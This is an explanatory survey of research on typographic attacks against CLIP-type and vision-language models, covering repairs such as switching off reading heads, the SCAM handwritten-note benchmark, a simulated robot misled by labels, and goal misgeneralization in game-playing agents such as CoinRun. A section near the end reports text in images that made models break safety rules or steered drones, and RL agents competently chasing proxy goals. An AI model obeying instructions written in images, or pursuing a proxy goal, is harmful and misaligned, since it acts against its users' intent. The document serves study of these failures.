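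The highest-scoring head in the smallest model makes a similar adjustment by itself, giving more weight to the patches when the picture contains text, including watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its total weight on the patches was higher for a picture with added text than for one without it 88.7 percent of the time.

### How much the repair recovers

The table shows accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes, with models ordered by size. The last column gives results for a much simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the words in each picture and a program blurs them before the picture goes to the unaltered model.

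| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary pictures, before and after | Wrong word, before | Wrong word, heads off | Wrong word, text blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
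| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching the heads off raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points, recovering 60 to 73 percent of the accuracy lost to the printed words. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than a point. Losses were occasionally larger on other datasets; ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food. Hufe and colleagues had selected the heads using printed words, but switching them off also helped with real handwriting, raising accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs by 9 to 31 points.

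With blurring, accuracy was still about 4 to 6 points lower than on ordinary pictures, probably in part because the words had covered some of the object. The repaired models all scored lower than with blurring, by 2 to 5 points for four of them and by 11 for ViT-G, so some of the printed word's influence probably reaches the class token through heads that stayed on.

The advantage of blurring might be smaller outside this test. Hufe and colleagues tried it only on words in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial, which a text detector should find more easily than a crumpled handwritten note. Blurring also has to run on every picture, whereas switching off heads is a single change to the model. Still, a user who only wants fewer errors on printed labels has little reason to prefer switching off heads, which is mainly valuable for what it reveals about the network.

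Hufe and colleagues also compared their method with Defense-Prefix, the learned token that changes only CLIP's text descriptions. On ViT-L, switching off heads did better on two collections of real attacks (71.0 against 62.2 percent, and 76.4 against 71.8). But on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, Defense-Prefix reached 82.8 percent and the head method only 60.6. Defense-Prefix leaves the image vector unchanged, so that vector already contained enough information to identify most of the objects in those photographs.

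They did not test attacks designed to get around the repair, and argue that such attacks aren't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text. But an attacker could still try different words, fonts and positions and keep whichever worked.

### What the models can no longer read

Hufe and colleagues tested reading on IIIT5K, a collection of words cropped from photographs. The model had to pick the right word from a short or a longer list:

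| Model | Short list, before | Short list, heads off | Longer list, before | Longer list, heads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 15.3% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% | 51.4% | 37.3% | 27.3% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 45.1% | 29.4% |

The losses range from 9 to 31 points. Hufe and colleagues call the repaired models "dyslexic" and recommend them only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading.

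None of the models lost the ability to read completely, which also suggests that the repair does not block all printed text. The models that lost the most reading ability were not the ones that resisted the attacks best. ViT-B and ViT-H both recovered a little over 70 percent of the accuracy they had lost to wrong words, but ViT-B's reading score on the short list fell by 30 points and ViT-H's by only 12. The amount of reading ability lost therefore depends on the model, and a better choice of heads might reduce it. A cropped word also fills the whole picture, so a repaired model may still read it with heads that contribute little when the word is a small part of a larger scene.

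### A wrong diagnosis printed on a skin photograph

For a user who wants to classify skin lesions, losing some ability to read may be acceptable. WhyLesionCLIP is a version of ViT-L adapted to photographs of skin lesions. Hufe and colleagues printed wrong diagnostic labels on photographs from four collections and selected the heads to switch off using the first one:

| Collection | Unaltered | Unaltered, heads off | Wrong label | Wrong label, heads off |
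| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

On ISIC2019, the model only has to decide whether a lesion is benign or malignant, and a printed word lowered its accuracy by more than 22 points. BCN20k has eight diagnoses and HAM10k has seven. The model misclassified most of the photographs in those two datasets even without an attack, so they provide weaker evidence of how an attack would affect a usable diagnostic tool. The repair worked best on the Melanoma collection, where it recovered 19 of the 22 lost points.

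The words were added digitally, and Hufe and colleagues did not study how often misleading text appears on clinical photographs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how likely the weakness is to cause a wrong diagnosis in practice.

Word probes trained on WhyXrayCLIP, a related model for X-rays, identified printed words better than the probes on the skin model did, perhaps because X-rays often carry markers such as an "R" for the right side. This doesn't establish that the X-ray model is easier to attack, because a probe measures only what information is present.

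### Finding the heads without labelled pictures

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures to decide which heads to switch off, and had to test the heads one by one. Liu et al. look instead at what each head passes on. They draw random directions in the space of the head's output and calculate how each patch affects the output along them. Let $V_j$ be what patch $j$ contributes along a direction, $A_j$ the attention it receives, and $F=\sum_j A_jV_j$ the head's total output along that direction. If $s_j$ is the attention score of patch $j$ before the softmax, then

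$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F).$$

More attention to a patch strengthens the output if the patch contributes more than the current average. For example, if a patch with text has $V=2$, a patch of grass has $V=0$, and each gets half the attention, then $F$ is 1. The derivative is then 0.5 for the text and −0.5 for the grass.

To score a head, the method averages the positive values over text patches and, separately, over other patches. The head's text score is the first average divided by the sum of the two. The method selects heads whose score is more than one standard deviation above the average for their layer. It needs 1,280 pictures with added text and less than a minute of computation for each model, whereas Hufe and colleagues' search took about an hour for the smallest model on the full training set.

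The repair raised average accuracy across five models from 57.7 to 77.0 percent on ImageNet pictures to which an image editor had added misleading text, such as neon signs, speech balloons and engraved plates. The share of these pictures for which the models predicted the written word fell from 34 to 10 percent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 81.5 to 81.0 percent.

Switching off more heads doesn't necessarily remove the remaining errors. In ViT-H, switching off 4 heads reduced the share of pictures that the model labeled with the written word to 27.1 percent on one benchmark. The share fell to 15.4 percent with 15 heads off and was still 14.0 percent with 24 off.

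In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, the same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) developed a second method, which requires neither class labels nor pictures with added text. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head, which describes the head's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each feature, they collected the pictures that activated it most and measured how similar CLIP's vectors for these pictures were. A feature for Siamese cats is activated by pictures that resemble each other, while a feature for print may be activated by a camera lens, a poster and a clock that have only lettering in common. A head is therefore likely to carry information about print if the pictures that activate each of its features have unusually low similarity, which they call a low Clarity Score.

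The Clarity Score fails if the pictures used to calculate it repeat the same few words. CLIP gives similar vectors to unrelated pictures with the same word on them, so a feature for text can look like a feature for an object. With only five words, the rank correlation between the score and the heads' measured effect fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in the smallest model. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, avoided the problem.

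The dictionary may not be needed to find the heads. A ranking based directly on gradients predicted their effects almost as well in the smallest model (0.65 against 0.71) and equally well in ViT-H.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of heads matters. For each model, they switched off 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set they had selected with the Clarity Score. On average, switching off the random sets changed accuracy under attack by between −5 and +8 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 to 12 points. Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy under attack by 13 to 23 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 3.3 points. A few random sets came close to that gain, probably because they included some of the same heads.

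In another comparison, the researchers replaced the added words with scrambled letters. The text scores ranked the heads in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in the smallest model and 0.79 in ViT-H. The heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms a word. In the smallest model, plain borders predicted the heads' effects nearly as well as real words did, so some of its heads may respond to anything at the edge of a picture. However, a head that attends to all writing can still pass on different information for "pizza" and "radio". Some heads must do so, because a probe on the class token can identify the word.

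### Suppressing heads only when they are unusually active

Switching heads off permanently affects every picture, including those without text. Liu and colleagues therefore developed an adaptive version. On pictures without text, they measured the size of each selected head's contribution to the class token, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a new picture with a contribution of size $\varphi$, the program suppresses the head only if

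$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta.$$

The threshold $\theta$ was chosen for each model using attacked pictures with known classes, so this step uses labels. The table gives averages over five models. RTA-100 contains 1,000 typographic attacks, and the last column uses ImageNet pictures with text added by an image editor.

| Repair | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | Edited ImageNet |
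| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score, always | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| Text score, always | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Text score, adaptive | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 76.2% |

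With the Clarity Score, the adaptive version lost almost no accuracy on ordinary pictures but gave up some of the gain under attack. It helped most with the largest model, where it lost 0.4 points, compared with 3.3 for permanent suppression. With the text score, permanent suppression already lost little accuracy, and adapting it made little difference.

The unmodified models reached 81.5 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures. Under attack, only the Clarity Score reached that level, and only on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs. Those photographs show different and probably easier objects, so the comparison means little. On the edited ImageNet pictures, the best method recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to the attack.

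Liu and colleagues expect suppression to impair reading but did not measure by how much. The adaptive version would probably impair it too. Unlike the gate in the simple score model, it depends on how strongly a head reacts to print, not on what the print is attached to, so it could also suppress the correct label on a bottle of olive oil. Liu and colleagues also warn that extremely warped or very faint text might not trigger the selected heads, which would leave room for other attacks.

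### Suppressing single features

An attention head may carry several kinds of information, and switching it off removes all of them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, worked with smaller units, the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This network learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set, so researchers can change one feature without changing the others.

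To find out which features have a specific effect on CLIP's output, Joseph and colleagues raised each feature to a high value and measured how the probabilities of thousands of words changed. Raising one feature made CLIP give nearly all the probability to "dragon". In a deep layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested passed their threshold for a clear effect. Most features had little effect or affected many unrelated words at once. The network's original units were about as likely to have a clear effect, but there are far fewer of them, and they covered less than a tenth as many concepts.

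Suppressing features that respond to text made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks, and worked best in the middle layers. Joseph and colleagues report that it outperformed the best existing defences, whereas Liu and colleagues describe it as comparable to Defense-Prefix. The same approach reduced the influence of the background on the Waterbirds dataset, so it isn't specific to text.

### Separate routes and shared concepts

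Separate routes into the class token could still carry the same concept. Suppose a photographed pizza adds a vector $p$ of length one to the class token. When the picture contains the word "pizza", the print heads add either $0.8p$ or $0.8q$, where $q$ is perpendicular to $p$ and also has length one. If the vector for the description "a photo of a pizza" points halfway between $p$ and $q$, both additions raise the description's score by the same amount, about 0.57 before rescaling.

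Switching off the print heads removes the addition in both cases and leaves the photographed pizza's $p$ unchanged. The attack, the repair and the accuracy on ordinary photographs would be the same whether the word and the object share a direction, as in the first case, or have separate ones, as in the second.

The forgetting matrix provides better evidence because it acts on the finished vector. If print moved that vector only in the directions that objects use, removing the effect of print should also have ruined object recognition. It didn't, so much of what print contributes must lie in other directions. But the matrix was trained on random strings, few of which named an ImageNet class. It may have removed the information about letters while leaving a smaller shift towards what a word names. Materzyńska and colleagues could have checked this by repeating their test of matching photographs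 with pictures of words after the projection, but they report it only for the original vector.

A more direct test would compare what the print heads add for the word "pizza" with what the other heads add for a photograph of a pizza. If the two were more alike than what the heads add for unrelated words and objects, reading and object recognition would share at least part of a representation. Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues reported this comparison.

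The repairs prevent the error by keeping most of the word's influence away from the concept, so they are not counterexamples to the necessity claim. The results fit the repair claim better, because people can undo much of the inheritance if they accept some loss of reading ability. A user could avoid part of that loss by keeping the print heads on to read a road sign and switching them off to identify an object. The model would then retain both abilities, but someone outside it would have to decide which setting each picture needs.

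## Written labels in newer vision-language models and robots

CLIP can only pick the closest description from a list. A vision-language model passes the image encoder's output to a language model, which writes an answer to the user's question. It could therefore answer "an apple with a note that says iPod", and a user could ask it specifically about the fruit. But many such models use CLIP or a similar network as their image encoder, so they may also mistake the apple for an iPod.

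If a vision-language model calls the apple an iPod, there are three possible explanations:

- It cannot see the apple, because the image encoder's output contains too little information about the fruit.
- It sees the apple but gives the word more weight.
- It treats the word as an instruction. For example, it recognises the apple but obeys a note that tells it to report an iPod.

Each failure needs a different remedy. A model that can't detect the apple needs a better image encoder, while one that gives the word too much weight needs to use the encoder's output differently. A model that follows the note as an instruction has to learn to distinguish its user's requests from text in the picture.

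### Handwritten notes beside everyday objects

Nine people took the photographs in *SCAM* with their own phones in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word or phrase on it. The photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 written words or phrases, such as "lemon" and "no left turn". For comparison, the researchers made a copy of every photograph with the writing covered in the note's colour. The note still hides the same part of the scene, so any difference in accuracy between the two versions comes from the writing.

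They first tested 99 CLIP-type models, which had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. The handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 points on average, and larger notes lowered it more. This average includes 13 models trained on fairly small datasets, whose accuracy was about the same with and without the writing, probably because they had barely learned to recognize written words. Accuracy for the other 86 fell by roughly 30 points on average.

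Model size made no noticeable difference, but training method may have. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, scores each image-caption pair separately during training instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. Two SigLIP models averaged 75.8 percent on the photographs with handwriting, while two CLIP models trained on the same data averaged 69.0 percent.

*SCAM* also covers 12 vision-language models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers asked each model what the image showed and gave it the same two options. The table shows 11 of them:

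| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word visible | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
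| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

(The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.) In 2024, Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open models. The more powerful ones were less easily distracted but still made mistakes. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, so these scores don't measure how often current models make the error.

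All the models recognised nearly every object when the writing was covered. According to *SCAM*, the LLaVA models all use the same OpenAI image encoder. With the writing visible, that encoder chose the object in only 33.9 percent of the photographs when tested alone, while the largest LLaVA model chose it in 84.9 percent. Unless LLaVA's own training changed the encoder a great deal, the encoder's output must have contained enough information to identify most of the objects. The smaller LLaVA models' errors are therefore more likely to come from giving the word too much weight than from failing to detect the object.

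CLIP's score understates the image information available to a language model, because CLIP compares descriptions with a single vector summarizing the image, while LLaVA's language model receives separate vectors for the image's patches.

The size of the language model may not explain the improvement. The LLaVA models' language models differ in family as well as size, the 12B version of Gemma 3 did worse than the 4B version, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a LLaVA model just over a third of its size. The largest LLaVA model also answered more questions about text in photographs correctly than the smaller ones, so its resistance to misleading words didn't come from a weaker ability to read, as it did in the CLIP models whose reading heads researchers had switched off.

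### Warnings and a different encoder

Two simple remedies did not work. The first was to add a sentence to the question warning the model not to be fooled by typographic attacks, which left the models about as easy to mislead as before. Naming the printed word in the descriptions had helped CLIP considerably, but a general warning doesn't identify which word to discount.

In the second, the researchers trained a small LLaVA model with an image encoder that had resisted the attacks much better on its own:

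| Image encoder | Alone, word visible | In LLaVA, writing covered | In LLaVA, word visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 33.9% | 97.2% | 54.7% |
| CLIPA | 74.8% | 89.7% | 45.5% |

The new encoder made LLaVA less accurate in both conditions, and the writing lowered accuracy slightly more than it did with the old encoder (44 points versus 42). This weakens the claim in *SCAM* that vision-language models inherit the weakness of their image encoders. The researchers tried only two encoders and one small language model, and did not adjust the training settings for the new encoder, so a more careful attempt might succeed.

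### Suppressing the reading heads in larger models

RIO-Bench, short for "read or ignore", is a large set of questions about pictures that contain misleading text. In the part that Liu et al. used, a model has to ignore the text and answer a multiple-choice question from the rest of the picture. The questions come in three levels of difficulty.

Suppressing the reading heads in CLIP had raised accuracy under attack by 8 to 36 points, depending on the model and the dataset. Liu et al. then switched off such heads in the image encoders of seven vision-language models:

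| Model | Unaltered | Heads off | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 63.0% | 63.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 70.1% | 71.7% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | 65.0% | 66.1% | 1.1 |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 58.2% | 58.5% | 0.2 |
| InternVL3.5, 14B | 53.1% | 53.1% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 44.4% | 46.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 1.5 |

The paper calls the gains substantial, but none exceeds 2 points. Accuracy on pictures without misleading text changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. The largest models in the Qwen and InternVL families did worse than the 8B versions, so greater size doesn't reliably protect a model on this test.

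One possible reason for the small gains is that the text can affect the answer by another route. In CLIP, attention heads have to carry information about the text to the class token. Vision-language models often have no class token, and the language model receives the patch vectors directly. The vector for a patch that shows letters can carry information about them even if no head passes it on.

The researchers may also have chosen the wrong heads. They had no class token, so they used the patch in the top left corner as a substitute when they looked for heads that respond to text. They then deleted the heads' output for every patch, whereas the CLIP intervention redirected the heads' attention, so the two interventions aren't directly comparable.

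This experiment can't establish whether the models failed to detect the relevant objects or gave the text too much weight. Some of the questions may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the text. To separate these causes, researchers could train a simple classifier to identify the objects from the patch vectors. If the classifier succeeded on pictures that the full model got wrong, the image encoder would not be the source of the error.

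### An image encoder that follows instructions

CLIP's image encoder receives only the picture. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, developed an encoder, LIVE, that also receives the user's instruction. A text encoder $T$ first turns the instruction $q$ into a vector. A linear layer converts this into additional inputs for the image transformer, which processes them together with the patches of the picture $x$. The result is

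$$z = E\big(x, T(q)\big),$$

so the vector $z$ for a picture can change with the question.

 Mao and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write questions and answers about ImageNet photographs, which produced about 16.4 million examples. They then compared every picture and question $i$ in a batch with every answer $a_j$, using the loss

$$L_{ij}=\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_{ij}\,(s\,z_i\cdot T(a_j)+d)\big)\Big).$$

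Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer belongs to that picture and question and −1 if it doesn't. Training also adjusts the numbers $s$ and $d$. Lowering the loss moves $z_i$ towards the right answer and away from the others. Because the same photograph appears with different questions and answers, the encoder can't do well without using the question.

One of their illustrations is an apple with an "iPod" label. When the instruction asks about the text, LIVE's attention falls on the label, and when it asks about the fruit, the attention falls on the apple. This is a single picture, and the map shows where the attention went, not whether the answer was right. Their larger test used ImageNet pictures with the name of a wrong class printed on them:

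| Task | SigLIP 2, without instructions | LIVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the printed word | 10.5% | 39.0% |
| Name the object | 48.3% | 51.5% |

LIVE read the word much better when asked for it, but asking it to ignore the text raised its accuracy on the object by only 3 points. Instructions helped far more on MMVP, a benchmark with pairs of similar pictures that differ in some detail. LIVE answered 76.3 percent of its questions correctly, compared with 42.0 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. Given that result, the gain on labelled pictures was probably small because few of the ImageNet photographs LIVE learned from contained misleading labels, not because LIVE generally disregards instructions.

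LIVE works somewhat like the gate in the earlier score model, except that the question controls it instead of the place where the print appears. In the notation of that model, the score for concept $c$ becomes

$$S_c(q)=a(q)\,v_c+b(q)\,t_c,$$

with the weights on visual and written evidence now depending on the question. For the invented apple with a note, and with $a(q)=1$, "apple" wins if $b(q)$ is below 0.8 and "iPod" wins if it is higher. A question about the fruit could lower $b$ and a question about the note could raise it, so the same network could answer both correctly. A gate that depends only on the print's location can't do this, because the print is in the same place for both questions.

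The answer "iPod" has the same text vector whether it refers to a word or a device. The encoder doesn't have to confuse the two, since the question can determine whether the written word or the device moves the picture's vector towards that answer. But LIVE doesn't refute the necessity claim, because it still named the wrong thing in nearly half of the labelled pictures, and Mao and colleagues did not test whether words and objects share a representation inside the encoder.

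The method also relies on the user to ask a specific question, since "What is this?" leaves unclear whether the note or the fruit matters. Because LIVE needed millions of specially written questions, it is better evidence for the repair claim than against the default claim.

### Two phrases in the same place

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different kind of conflict in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*. They made 300 images, each with two phrases of equal length printed on top of each other. Thin, sharp outlines form the letters of one phrase, and soft shading forms the letters of the other. In their example, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

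Ten people and six models transcribed the images at two sizes. The models were the newest in their product lines at the time. The table shows how often people and three of the models got a whole phrase right. These models had received a prompt that explained the two layers and told them to ignore the outlines when reading the shading:

| | Outlined phrase, large image | Shaded phrase, large image | Outlined phrase, small image | Shaded phrase, small image |
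| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.7% |

None of the six models read more than 1 percent of the shaded phrases in the large images. In the small images (64 by 64 pixels), the thin outlines disappeared, and the models read the shading better than people did or almost as well. The models could therefore recognise the shaded letters, but not while the outlines were visible.

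This looks more like a failure to detect one phrase than a preference for the other. The prompt asked for both phrases, so the models did not have to choose. Some models did return a second phrase, but it was usually unrelated to the shaded one, with a few letters sometimes right. If the language model had received a clear representation of the shading, the instruction to read it should have helped more often.

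People had some advantages in this test, since they had no time limit and could squint or move away from the screen, which blurs the outlines much as shrinking the image does. A model that could make a smaller copy of the image might do as well as people did. İncidelen and colleagues also didn't test each phrase alone at the larger size, so they can't rule out that the shading is hard for models to read at that size even without outlines.

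The results show that a model can read one piece of text nearly perfectly while missing another that people find easy to read. They don't establish whether these newer models would call a labelled apple an iPod, because the images set one word against another rather than a word against an object.

### A robot that picked up the label

*Not What You Asked For* examines what happens when a robot acts on a mistaken label. In a simulated home, the robot has to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to another place.

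Printed words don't fool the robot's original object detector, so the researchers added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on models like it. For each item in view, CLIP compared a cropped picture with the name of the wanted object, and the robot accepted the item if their cosine similarity was above 0.28. Without misleading labels, wanted objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other items between 0.17 and 0.25. A label with the object's name scored about as high as the object itself, so no threshold could separate the two.

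Even without such labels, the robot completed the full task in only 10 of 1,199 trials. In another 49, it failed only when it tried to put the object down. The researchers repeated these 59 trials with a label in the scene, so that they could be fairly sure any new error was due to the label.

The robot picked up the wrong item in 40 of the 59 trials, or 68 percent. In 37 of these it took the label itself, and in the other three it took a knife with the label visible behind it. In seven of those 40 trials it also delivered the wrong item to its destination. The label had no effect in the other 19 trials, apparently because CLIP didn't get a clear view of it.

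One misclassification was enough because the robot stored CLIP's result in a map of the home and did not check it again before picking up the item. The researchers suggest checking an item from several angles, or once more before grasping it. Neither check would help much if the label were readable each time and CLIP made the same mistake. They also suggest detecting printed text and requiring separate confirmation when it is present, which seems more promising.

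The researchers added the vulnerable component themselves, placed the label where the robot was likely to see it first, and ran everything in simulation, so the 68 percent figure is not an estimate of how often household robots would fail. They also misled an existing navigation program that uses CLIP, but they don't report how often.

The errors mostly support the idea that the model gives a word too much weight. The label was only a piece of paper, but the name on it was enough for CLIP to identify it as the object. The knife is a closer parallel to the labelled apple, because a real object was visible. But the robot used CLIP only to check whether the crop looked enough like the wanted object, not whether it looked more like a knife. Part of the error therefore comes from the options the system checked, as with CLIP's class descriptions.

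### Text that a model treats as an instruction

None of these experiments tested whether models follow instructions written in a picture. The labels shown to the robot only named objects. A few *SCAM* notes contain words such as "stop", but the models could answer only with the object's name or the word on the note.

İncidelen and colleagues cite one study in which requests written in images got models to break their safety rules, and another in which models followed text that people could not see. *Not What You Asked For* describes CHAI, a study of drones and ground vehicles controlled by vision-language models. Text on signs changed what the vehicles did, and these attacks succeeded more than 87 percent of the time in experiments with real robotic vehicles.

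A model that follows an instruction on a sign may have identified everything in the scene correctly, so better object recognition wouldn't necessarily prevent the error. Better reading might even make it more common. *SCAM* found that larger LLaVA models were better at both reading text and resisting misleading names. But it also cites a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues, which used text in images to redirect models to a different task and found that models that read better resisted less. The two results are compatible if a stronger language model is better at recognising that a note doesn't name the object beside it, but also better at carrying out a request written on the note.

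## Game-playing agents that learn a proxy goal

Programmers gave the household robot its task of fetching a named object, and it picked up labels because CLIP misidentified them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do from rewards. It receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total. If two things always accompany the reward, the agent may learn to pursue the wrong one.

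### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing game-playing agents. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always test an agent on new ones.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

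An ordinary test would not have revealed the proxy goal, because the coin was at the right end of every level, including the new ones. In *Understanding RL Vision*, which analyses a similar network, agents trained on 100 levels completed 62 to 64 percent of new levels, and agents trained on 100,000 completed more than 99 percent. The varied layouts taught the agents to play well on unfamiliar levels.

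Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and counted how often the agent got a randomly placed coin in 50,000 levels. For comparison, they used a policy that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right:

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Trained agent | 59.13% |

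The coin often lies on the agent's path, so even a policy that cannot see the coin gets it more than half the time. The trained agent's advantage over that policy is less than 4 points and may come entirely from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind it.

Making the coin invisible is a more direct test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization* with their own CoinRun agents, which earned almost the same average reward as when the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

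### How much variety was enough

The agents improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, and raising that share helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also collect it elsewhere.

This result is more encouraging than the experiments with artificial data, in which networks kept using a simple cue that was wrong 5 percent of the time. One likely reason is that those networks had to learn a complicated rule to use the better cue, while a coin is easy to recognise.

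Position was a more persistent cue in a second game, in which a mouse must find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using position until the region was quite large.

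Another version of the maze removed position as a cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way. The agent therefore usually followed colour rather than shape, although nothing in training favoured either.

The proxy can also be a step towards the reward. In a game with keys and chests, the agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half. Sometimes it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

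### Failures of capability and failures of goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. In a capability failure, it no longer acts competently. In their conference slides, the example is a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by changing the contrast. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts competently but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on.

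To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent takes. One treats it as an attempt to maximise some reward $R$, and the other as the output of a "device" $d$, a policy that need not aim at anything. Averaging over possible rewards and devices gives

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

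where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

They tested the definition on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation:

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is goal-directed |
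| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies all four paths as intended, but the researchers constructed the paths themselves and did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun agent. They also note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low reward".

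Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. In the new setting, the model's behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one, but the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little more training or a better prompt would get it to do the task.

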